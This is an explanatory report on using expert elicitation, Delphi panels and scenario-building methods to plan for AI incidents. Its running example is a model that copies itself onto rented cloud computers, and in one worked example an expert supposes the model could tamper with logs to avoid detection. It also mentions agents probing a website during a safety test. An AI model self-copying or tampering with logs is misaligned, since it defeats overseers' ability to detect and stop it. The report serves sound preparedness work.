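# Expert elicitation for building AI incident scenarios for contingency planning

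## Why contingency plans for AI incidents rely on expert judgement

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining and recording experts' judgements where data are missing. The method developed in the mid-twentieth century. By 2010 its users included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US Environmental Protection Agency (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010, *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*). Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now have a newer use for it, because they must prepare for serious accidents and attacks involving AI that have never happened.

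A contingency plan sets out in advance who in an organisation will do what, with which powers and resources, if a given kind of event occurs. Here the event is an AI incident, meaning one in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes serious harm or nearly does. Definitions differ on whether an incident must cause actual harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "AI hazard" for an event that is only potentially harmful. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, also includes near harms. The wider definition suits planning because a near miss tests the same alarms and phone lines as a disaster.

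Planners test a contingency plan against scenarios to find out whether it would work. A scenario describes a sequence of events from a trigger to a harm, and is not meant as a prediction.

### What a planner needs from a scenario

Suppose that an AI company's unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how much a planner can work out from a bare description. The planner can ask who would detect the copy, which agency would be responsible for the response and whom it should consult, and what legal powers officials would need to stop the model, such as access to the cloud provider or authority to order a shutdown.

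The same researchers also ask whether officials could carry out each measure a government might take within the scenario's timescale without having prepared it beforehand. A court order that takes three weeks would come too late to stop a model that spreads in an afternoon. So a planner needs to know what triggers the incident, how fast it unfolds, who notices it, who is in charge and what powers are available, none of which requires estimating how likely the incident is or when it will happen.

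A forecast states how likely an event is by a given date, as in "There is a 5% chance that a model will escape in this way before the end of 2028." After 2028, anyone can check whether the escape took place. A scenario fails if its steps contradict one another or if it is too vague to show who would have to act, not if the events never happen. Safety engineers have long treated scenarios and forecasts as parts of the description of a risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1981 definition of risk with three components: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The scenario supplies the first component and the forecast supplies the second.

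A roughly correct forecast does not guarantee a good plan. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that arrived was COVID-19, which people without symptoms could pass on, and British preparations had not allowed for that. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues take this as evidence against preparing for whichever event ranks highest on likelihood and impact. They regard AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. They advise building capabilities that would help across many scenarios.

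Touzet and colleagues put more weight on numbers. They argue that scenarios cannot support real decisions about trade-offs unless they come with estimates of likelihood and harm, and that estimates alone leave parts of the risk unexamined. Which side is right depends on the decision. The steps for shutting down an escaped model are the same whether the chance of escape is 1% or 20%, but the amount of money worth spending on them is not, and a ministry that can afford only one of two measures needs at least a rough estimate of the odds.

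Planning without probabilities still requires experts. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues wanted to rate 65 government capabilities against 28 scenarios, which would take thousands of judgements. Their small team rated only 13 of the capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and they identify elicitation as the method's bottleneck.

### The limits of incident records

Planners could instead consult records of past incidents. By mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached Incident 1828. That incident involves AI agents that tried to exploit a research organisation's website during a safety evaluation, and is one of the year's cases of AI models reaching into outside systems during tests. At about the same time, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed roughly ten times as many entries, about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

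Most of that gap comes from differences in method. The OECD's software automatically gathers events from the news, and it includes hazards. Its entries for November 2026 include Norway's restrictions on new data centres and a German official's prediction of job losses over the next 15 years. The software can also split one event into several entries if newspapers cover it again more than four days later, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a study by a different team with the same lead author.

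That study's main warning is that a raw count of incident reports mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. For example, the researchers estimated that people in the United States had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and that about 2.4 million of them included a harmful or inadequate response. For 2025, they estimated 12 million conversations, 4 million of them with a bad response. The number of bad responses rose by two thirds, while their share of the conversations fell from 60% to about a third. Over the same two years, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. The estimates are rough, since they extend OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot, but they show how reports can rise sharply while the rate of harm falls.

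Many harms never enter an incident database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that an AI system contributed to it, record it and pass the record to a person who publishes it. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car easily meets these conditions, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press probably does not. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of companies' risk disclosures, warns that reliance on media coverage biases the databases towards large, English-speaking firms.

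Editors' choices also affect which incidents readers find in a database. The AI Incident Database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a conspicuous cluster from Kosovo. The cluster exists because the editor, Daniel Atherton, came across reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) cautions readers against treating such clusters as measures of frequency.

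AI companies know more about failures of their own systems than outsiders do. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), developers can collect comprehensive data on incidents, but outsiders cannot analyse the data that companies keep internal. New reporting laws will give outsiders only slightly more access. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues note that California's law covers a handful of leading developers and does not require public disclosure, and that the authorities who receive reports under the EU's AI Act have no mandate to publish them.

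Better reporting would fix some of these faults, but it would not show how often the most severe events happen, because those have not occurred. A short record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. A disaster with a one-in-ten chance of happening each year has about a 35% chance of not happening in ten years. Even that calculation assumes a constant risk, which is not a safe assumption when AI systems change so fast. The two largest groups in the batch of entries from mid-2026 are scams and political influence operations. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match in 2021 and an earthquake warning system that failed in 2023. Entries like these provide a good deal of evidence about the misuse of older or simpler systems, but very little about what a far more capable one could do.

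Evidence is scarcer for some threats than for others. Analysts of cyberattacks can correct a bad estimate using catalogues of software flaws, breach reports and trials on practice networks. The modern base rate for sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concludes that estimates cannot be validated against attacks that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and describes advanced AI as a case of "radical uncertainty", in which people cannot even conceive of all the events that matter.

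Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out another drawback of the databases for planners. The compilers sort failures by cause and by harm, so an official who wants to know which failures would call for the same emergency power has to work that out alone.

### What experts can supply

Laboratory tests of AI models are another source of evidence, and they at least concern current systems. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 specialists to compare such tests with historical records and expert judgement. A test can indicate that a model is capable of something dangerous, but it is a poor guide to how likely anyone is to use that capability or how much damage would follow. Both depend on the attackers, the targets and the defences, so someone has to use judgement to estimate them.

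Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) describes elicited judgements as a valuable addition to other evidence. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues take a stricter view and would use direct measurement where it exists, then estimates pieced together from partial sources, and only then expert judgement. They would decline to give an estimate if the experts' plausible range spanned more than a factor of 100, or if the experts could not agree at all.

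Experts can identify overlooked risks as well as estimate numbers. Knol and colleagues describe a study of genetically modified crops whose organisers asked experts which concerns might be missing from existing risk assessments. In another study, on the spread of *Campylobacter* bacteria through chicken processing, the researchers' mathematical model required values that no expert could reasonably estimate, so they asked about quantities the experts knew well and calculated the missing values from the answers. Planners for AI incidents likewise need people who can identify which events to plan for and who can break a question that no one can answer directly into parts that people can answer.

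In the largest recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if present trends continue. Catastrophic harm means, for example, over a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Incident databases could not have produced these figures and cannot yet be used to confirm or refute them, so the estimates depend on expert judgement.

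Whether to believe such figures depends partly on the experts' calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events occur. If a weather forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain on many days and it rains on about one in ten of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on three in ten, the forecaster is badly calibrated and is understating the chance of rain. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, and catastrophes may happen once or never, so organisers have to test their experts on other questions.

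Elicitation also has drawbacks. Jackson and colleagues call it slow, expensive and prone to mental biases, and say it usually needs an experienced facilitator. It also depends on the evidence it is meant to supplement, because experts with no data to start from struggle to give informed answers. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating it as a cheap replacement for needed research. Knol and colleagues see its results as a provisional basis for policy until that research is done.

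### From panel to plan

The work runs in five stages. Organisers often have to go back a stage, for instance when they discover during estimation that two experts have understood a scenario differently.

1. Organisers choose a panel. If its members share a profession, an employer or a country, they may also share blind spots that no later stage will reveal.

2. The panel generates scenarios. Familiar threats can crowd out the rest, as when 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism.

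3. Experts estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do. They may give precise figures with little behind them, and where an event has no precedent there is no record to expose the mistake.

4. Planners select the scenarios to prepare for, since they cannot afford to prepare for all of them. A cut-off based on likelihood can remove the most damaging event from the list because its estimated probability was low, or because nobody could estimate it.

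5. Planners assign tasks, powers and resources, rehearse the plan and revise it as AI systems change. If they skip the revision they end up guarding against an old threat: according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, the US scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and went on shaping the list of capabilities long after the dangers had moved.

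## How a Delphi panel works, round by round

In 1951, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. According to *The Delphi Technique*, a later overview of the method, the experts had to reason from the viewpoint of Soviet strategic planners. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but no country had suffered an attack on the scale the panel was considering. Planners for AI incidents also have to make estimates without a close precedent.

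The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered five questionnaires, and none of them knew who had given which answer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360, so the highest estimate went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. The work stayed secret for a decade. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described it publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, giving its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

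The experiment showed that repeated questionnaires can bring experts' answers closer together. Nobody could tell whether the answers had also become more accurate, and the same doubt applies to AI panels today.

Members of a Delphi panel answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of the others' answers and reasons. The organisers usually report the average of the final answers. In an ordinary committee, a dominant member can sway the rest, discussion can drift from the problem, and members feel pressure to compromise. Dalkey's *Delphi* presents the method as a way to reduce all three problems.

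Practice varies a good deal. The number of Delphi studies may have passed a thousand by 1974, but Linstone and Turoff (1975) still called the technique "more of an art than a science" in *The Delphi Method*.

### From question to final answer

The organisers start by turning a planner's worry into questions that every panellist will interpret the same way. For the scenario in which an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, they could ask, "How many hours would pass before the developer noticed the copy?" "How soon would we catch a rogue AI?" would be a poor question, because experts may differ on what counts as catching it and the word "rogue" encourages emotional answers.

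The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, cite a 1940 American survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said so when the question spelt out that this meant letting radicals hold meetings. Rowe and Wright advise organisers to state both sides of an outcome, for instance that 60% of people would survive and 40% would die, because people choose differently when they read only one side. They also advise leaving out irrelevant details, since respondents tend to assume that everything in a question matters.

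People are often overconfident when they judge the chance of a single event, and do better when they estimate how often events of that type occur. In one study that Rowe and Wright describe, 80% of entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, although the survival rate for new businesses was as low as 33%. An organiser can counter this by asking how many businesses out of 100 survive. This is often impossible for AI incidents, because an event without precedent has no obvious group of similar cases. The organisers must then ask for a probability, but they can check that each expert's figures are consistent. For example, the chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not should add up to 100%. Most people pass this check, but when a question has several possible outcomes, their figures more often add up to more than 100%.

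The next step is a pilot, which catches questions that experts misread. Without one, two panellists who understand a term differently will appear to disagree about the world. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 24 AI risks, had six experts think aloud while they used its scale of harm. The draft scale classed a financial loss above $10 billion as catastrophic. The pilot showed that this threshold was too low, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year, so the study raised it to $100 billion. However, the level below still ended at $10 billion, so no level covered losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

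Rowe and Wright recommend recruiting experts from different specialisms whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem, because averaging cancels out errors in different directions but not an error that everyone makes. They suggest five to 20 people, though the evidence on size is limited. Two experiments with panels of three to 11 members found no clear difference in accuracy. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more. When Jolson and Rossow ran separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel in 1971, each panel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from its own field and less accurate on others.

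In the first round, panellists answer alone and give their reasons. Answers are anonymous, so a junior engineer's argument can count for as much as a famous professor's. In the classical version, this round is open-ended. Panellists say which issues matter, and the organisers merge their replies into a questionnaire for later rounds. Most organisers now skip that stage and start with fixed questions. This saves time but gives panellists less chance to point out that the organisers have asked about the wrong thing, which is a real loss when the subject is an incident nobody has seen.

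The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, which often includes the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers). *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which experts fill in four questionnaires, and anyone whose answer falls outside the interquartile range must defend it or reconsider. Rowe and Wright would collect reasons from everyone, because two experts can give the same number for quite different reasons.

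An experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996) suggests that panellists benefit more from seeing each other's reasons than from seeing the group's average. They compared panellists who saw only the average, panellists who saw only the others' reasons, and panellists who answered again without any feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be towards the correct answer. The larger changes in the other two groups did not tend to improve accuracy. An organiser who sends out only the median may therefore see large changes in the forecasts but little improvement in accuracy.

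After reading the summary, panellists revise their answers or keep them. Anonymity helps again here, because people can change their minds without losing face.

The rounds should end once the answers stop changing, even if the experts still disagree. If panellists have good grounds for their different estimates, further rounds only pressure them to agree. Rowe and Wright think that three rounds are generally enough. One study they reviewed found that estimates improved until the fourth round, while another found that accuracy peaked at the third and then fell. Some panellists also drop out with each extra round, which would help if they were the least accurate forecasters, but they may just be the busiest.

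Organisers usually calculate the final figure as the median or mean of the experts' estimates, weighting every expert equally. Unequal weights would help if the organisers knew who was best at the task. But experts' ratings of their own expertise are unreliable, so fair weights require some outside test of performance.

Several variants change how panellists exchange views. In a real-time Delphi, a computer updates the summary as answers arrive, which removes the wait between rounds. The nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol, a more recent relative of Delphi, let panellists talk between private estimates. Talking ought to allow a deeper exchange, but it also restores fluent speakers' influence, and Rowe and Wright found no compelling evidence that nominal groups are more accurate than Delphi panels. Some researchers have also begun to replace human panellists with language models.

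### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study's 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantive pieces of research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and put a self-nomination form online. They invited 826 people through the database and nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey.

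The 24 risks came from a catalogue that sorts 1,725 documented risks into broad types, such as fraud, loss of privacy and environmental harm. Experts rated only the types they said they knew about, so 163 people rated lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who thought severe harm likely and catastrophe possible might put 60 points on "severe", 10 on "catastrophic" and the rest on the lower levels. Each point stood for a probability of 1%, so an expert's probabilities for one risk could not add up to more than 100%. The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and harm to democracy. Catastrophic harm to democracy, for example, meant global democratic collapse or a permanent authoritarian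 regime.

Experts divided their points twice, under different assumptions about policy over the five years to 2030. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

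The first round took place in September 2025. In October the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and could revise their own answers. The researchers repeated the process in November. They filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which saved effort but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. 214 experts, or 79%, completed all three rounds.

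The table gives the results for the five risks that the panel considered most severe on average.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
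| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, a system pursuing the wrong goals or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Competitive dynamics" covers a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

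The intervals show how much the average might have differed with another set of similar experts, but they do not account for an error that all such experts share. The intervals also overlap heavily, and the five risks' average severity scores fall between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of one to five, so a planner should give little weight to the order of the risks.

Expected harm fell for all 24 risks under pragmatic mitigations. Only five risks stayed above 10% for catastrophe: the top three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The environmental figure rests on that small group of 34. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics fell the most, by about ten percentage points each. The experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, or the estimates may have fallen further because they started higher. The researchers say they cannot separate the two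 explanations with their data.

The panel also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it, which bears more directly on who should do what in a plan. The experts judged AI users and the affected public most vulnerable. They assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations). They considered information, finance and national security the most exposed industries.

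The MIT researchers counted these five-point ratings as reaching consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% for those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of that difference may come from the scale, because everyone with a strong view ends up on its top point.

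For the estimates of harm, the researchers published the full distributions instead of applying the rule, because a single verdict of "consensus" would have hidden how uncertain each expert was. The panel disagreed most about the extremes. Most experts expected substantial harm on average, but they differed sharply over how many points to assign to catastrophe, so an average of 21.5% can combine some very low estimates with some very high ones.

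The paper lists several limits of the study. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each rated the areas they had chosen to work on. Of the panellists whose region is known, 79% came from Europe or North America. The panellists were specialists without a tested record as forecasters, and in earlier studies specialists often gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters did. According to the paper, the percentages are summaries of belief, and a small change in the wording of the harm scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The levels may also not match across kinds of harm, since a permanent global dictatorship is arguably far worse than a loss of $100 billion.

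The ranking also depended on the question. When the researchers asked all the experts which three risks worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it came 20th for severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have overrated risks outside their own field or cared about harms the scale did not capture.

The study's main gap for a contingency planner is that it ranks categories of risk and does not describe events. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with a commercial chatbot. The alarms, agencies and legal powers needed for the first would do little against the second. Two experts who both gave catastrophe 20 points may have had different events in mind. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under either of the top two rows of the table. The RAND panel of 1951 had a narrower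 task, because its organisers had already chosen the attacker, the weapon and the damage. A government can use the MIT ranking to decide which categories deserve scenarios, but someone still has to write the scenarios.

### Does agreement mean accuracy?

Delphi panels nearly always converge. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) summarises RAND's early experiments, in which the spread of answers usually shrank from round to round, mostly between the first and second. Convergence improves the group's answer if the people who know least move most, but people may also move because they dislike being in a minority.

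Suppose five experts estimate how many hours a developer would take to notice that a model had escaped. They answer 10, 12, 15, 20 and 60, and the true figure is 50. The organisers report a median of 15, and the fifth expert, embarrassed to be so far out, drops to 20. The range shrinks from 50 hours to 10, which makes the panel look much more certain. But the median is still 15, the mean has fallen from 23.4 to 15.4, and the panel has lost its only estimate close to the true figure.

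Delphi was strongly criticised from within RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment* (published as a book, *Delphi Critique*, in 1975), drew on about 150 studies and concluded that the method produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Sackman objected that organisers had no repeatable way of deciding who was an expert, that vague questions gave ambiguous results, and that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of lay people. The most serious objection was that organisers rarely checked the answers against independent facts. Sackman wanted companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its worth.

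Sackman judged Delphi mainly against professional standards for questionnaires and psychological experiments. He admitted that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. Some experimental evidence already supported Delphi. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) had given groups of students factual questions with known answers. Anonymous feedback usually made the groups more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made them less accurate.

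In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments available by the end of the 1990s. Delphi groups outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. Compared with the average judgment of people who did not interact, Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured methods.

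Rowe and Wright's later chapter classes only five of the 12 studies that favoured Delphi as showing statistically significant improvements over the rounds, and two of those five may report the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been chance. The last two found an advantage only under certain conditions. One was the study of computing staff and naval personnel. In the other, by Parenté and colleagues, panels became better over the rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would happen. That is a worrying result for AI incident planning, because whether an event will happen is often what a ministry most wants to know.

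The experiments also differ from the panels that governments would assemble. Many used students, and many asked for facts that could be looked up in an almanac. A 1975 study by Brockhoff seemed to show that Delphi did better than face-to-face groups on almanac questions but worse on forecasts, although the forecasts may have been harder. Laboratory panels also tended to send out averages without reasons, so their results may understate the accuracy of a well-run Delphi. In two comparisons with people who answered again without any feedback, the feedback either added nothing or made the estimates worse.

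On balance, the evidence favours a Delphi panel over a committee meeting and, more weakly, over a simple average. Those results weaken Sackman's broader dismissal of the method, but the objection to treating consensus as proof is still sound. Most of the comparisons measured how accurate the group's answer was, and a group's average can become slightly more accurate while the range of its answers narrows far more than its knowledge justifies. A planner therefore has good reason to use the final median but much less reason to assume the truth lies within the final range.

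Some questions have no true answer. The MIT researchers describe disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely a matter of fact, which better evidence could settle, and disagreement about who is responsible as largely a matter of values. Agreement about responsibility can still be useful, even though nobody can score it for accuracy, because a contingency plan depends on people accepting the tasks they are assigned.

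Organisers can guard against false agreement with little extra work. The first-round estimates are independent, so organisers can publish their full spread beside the final one to show how much the panel moved. They can also keep the reasons given by experts who stayed outside the majority. If one expert thinks a developer would take 60 hours to notice an escaped model because the model could tamper with the logs, the planner learns of a sequence of events that the other four may have overlooked.

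## How experts build scenarios for events that have not happened

Scenario writers need more candidate incidents than the first few they think of, and they must then develop each one into a sequence of events detailed enough to test a plan.

Morphological analysis is one established way to build a set of scenarios. The organisers list the factors that matter most, write down the possible states of each, combine the states systematically and remove contradictory combinations. The result includes combinations that nobody would have thought of unprompted. The number of combinations grows quickly, because every extra factor with two states doubles it.

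### From 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which provides scientific advice to the British government, used this method in 2023 to help officials test their AI policies. More than 70 experts from industry, academia and government contributed to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The team first used workshops and desk research to identify 27 uncertain aspects of AI's future, such as whether models would improve themselves and how much global conflict there would be. It then grouped these into five factors and gave each two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

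| Factor | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement, with humans overseeing systems that respond to requests | Early human-level general AI that sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Large technology companies control most systems, and chips and data are scarce | Start-ups and open-source developers run many systems, and chips and data are plentiful |
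| Safety | Safety measures keep pace with the technology | Safety measures lag behind, and AI runs some critical systems anyway |
| Level and distribution of use | AI is part of many daily activities, and the public likes it | AI is less common in daily life, and the public dislikes it |
| Geopolitical context | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge |

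Two outcomes for each of five factors make 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other one and removed the combinations that seemed incoherent or particularly implausible, which left 13. The experts then voted, which helped the team pick five that were varied and interesting enough to be useful. Testing outcomes in pairs saves work, but if experts wrongly reject a pair outright, they remove all eight of the 32 combinations that contain it.

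The final five scenarios included "AI Wild West", in which many groups run moderately capable systems and criminals have tools made for them, and "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slower than investors hoped. GO-Science left new action by the British government out of all five so that officials could test their own policies against each. It also left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought reaching one would require government action. The team prepared the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and accepts that it may have missed some evidence.

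Each scenario describes the world in 2030, which is much broader than an incident. An emergency official could not learn from "AI Wild West" who should respond to an incident, but could learn about the conditions in which one would happen, for example that the system causing it might belong to any of many small operators. Departments have to add the detail themselves. The Department of Health and Social Care, for instance, later took three of the office's scenarios, treated highly capable AI as a certainty, and asked clinicians, regulators and people from the AI sector whether the results were credible for hospitals and care homes.

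The health department worked from a newer set, presented in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026). The team kept the method and most of the factors. It made job losses a sixth factor because the old list had conflated how widely people use AI with how AI affects employment. It also moved shortages of chips and data under capability. Four of the five scenarios are rewritten from earlier ones. The fifth, "Augmented Growth", is a new and fairly hopeful future in which AI does most of what a remote worker can do, but people stay involved and find new jobs. To make room for it, the team merged two older scenarios about dangerous advanced AI into one called "Take-Off".

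Thirteen government departments and agencies took part in the workshops for the update. Sixteen outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice. Most came from universities and research organisations, but they included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM, companies that build AI systems.

### Crossing attackers, targets and methods

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, builds its grid from the parts of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines three lists. The first ranks attackers in five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The second lists possible targets, such as hospitals, banks and transport systems, and the third lists types of attack. Together they give 560 combinations.

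The researchers cut these down in two steps. They first keep combinations that represent each kind of attacker and have been common in the past, and drop unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. They then favour scenarios that show how AI changes the danger by making attackers more skilled, letting them do more at once, or making something possible for the first time. Cybersecurity specialists check the choices along the way. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), turns the selection into nine models with tentative risk estimates, so fewer than one combination in 50 was kept.

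SaferAI's grid gives contingency planners a starting point much closer to an incident than the British grid does. A combination such as "a criminal group extorts money from a hospital" already suggests who will raise the alarm and which agencies will respond. But SaferAI's grid is narrower. It covers deliberate attacks, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit harms that spread slowly through society, such as disruption to the job market.

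### What pruning can throw away

A planner loses nothing by removing a combination that contains a real contradiction, but removing one that is only implausible is riskier, because it means judging likelihood before anyone has made an estimate. GO-Science used "plausible" to mean that the experts it had spoken to generally felt the scenario could happen. An event that most of them could not imagine would probably have been excluded.

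SaferAI's hobbyist illustrates the problem with relying on history. Amateurs have rarely threatened well-guarded sites because they lacked the skill, which AI may supply. Murray and colleagues also expect AI to attract less sophisticated attackers. Their search for novel scenarios partly makes up for the reliance on history, but it comes second and can only consider combinations that the first step has left in the set.

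The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, built a set of AI scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors, cut them to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations of answers. The team then struck out pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. However, some combinations look contradictory only because of an unstated assumption.

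One of the triplets CFG removed combined a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement on AI safety. CFG reasoned that one company could not be at least a year ahead of all its rivals while America's lead over China was under a year. That is true only if the front-runner is American. If a Chinese company is a year ahead, both conditions hold, because "less than one year ahead" also covers an American developer that has fallen behind. The rule therefore removed a future that would surprise many Western governments and leave them trying to handle an incident at a company over which they had no authority.

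CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It said it did this "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. That is a reasonable choice for emergency planning, but it means the share of scenarios with misuse does not indicate how likely misuse is.

Organisers can also lose surprising ideas when they merge or revise scenarios. In the 2023 British set, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" described highly capable open-source models that caused serious harm through accidents and misuse. None of the five scenarios in the 2026 set combines the highest level of capability with wide access. The most capable systems appear only in "Take-Off", where the United States controls access, and openly available models dominate only in a future where progress has slowed. Yet GO-Science estimates that openly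 downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about three months. GO-Science warns that the real future may mix elements of several scenarios, but a busy department will probably test its plans against the five it receives.

Pruning by plausibility can remove the surprises that a planner needs. But nobody can write out 560 scenarios in full, and readers would give up on a set full of far-fetched ones. A workable compromise is to list every rejected combination with the reason for rejecting it, as CFG did for its main exclusions. The organisers can then revisit the combinations that would do great damage if the assumption behind their rejection proved wrong. They can also repeat the exercise when an assumption changes, which in AI may take only a few months. CFG had to write a new ending for one scenario after DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released competitive models midway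 through its project.

### Turning a candidate into a sequence of events

A surviving candidate scenario is usually one line long. Safety engineers have several methods for expanding it, and the scenario of the model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers can illustrate each one.

An event tree runs forward from a trigger, which here is the moment the copy starts to run. The writers then ask whether anyone notices within a day, if so, whether the cloud company suspends the account when asked, and whether the model has made another copy elsewhere by then. Three yes-or-no questions would give eight endings, but only six are possible because nobody will ask the company to suspend the account if nobody has noticed the copy. One of the six is easy to overlook: someone notices and the cloud company cooperates, but the incident continues because there is a second copy. A plan that ends with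 suspending one account would fail in that case, even if everyone carried it out correctly.

A fault tree starts with a harm and works backward to its causes. Suppose the harm is a copy of an AI system still running after three days. Two things must be true: the copy started, and nobody stopped it. Any one of several possible causes would be enough to explain the second. Perhaps nobody noticed the copy, or somebody noticed but could not find it, or somebody found it but had no power to act. The writers then break each cause down further. The method is good at exposing a single weakness that appears in several places. If the incident begins on a public holiday, for example, the developer's security team, the cloud company's lawyers and the government's duty office may all be short of staff.

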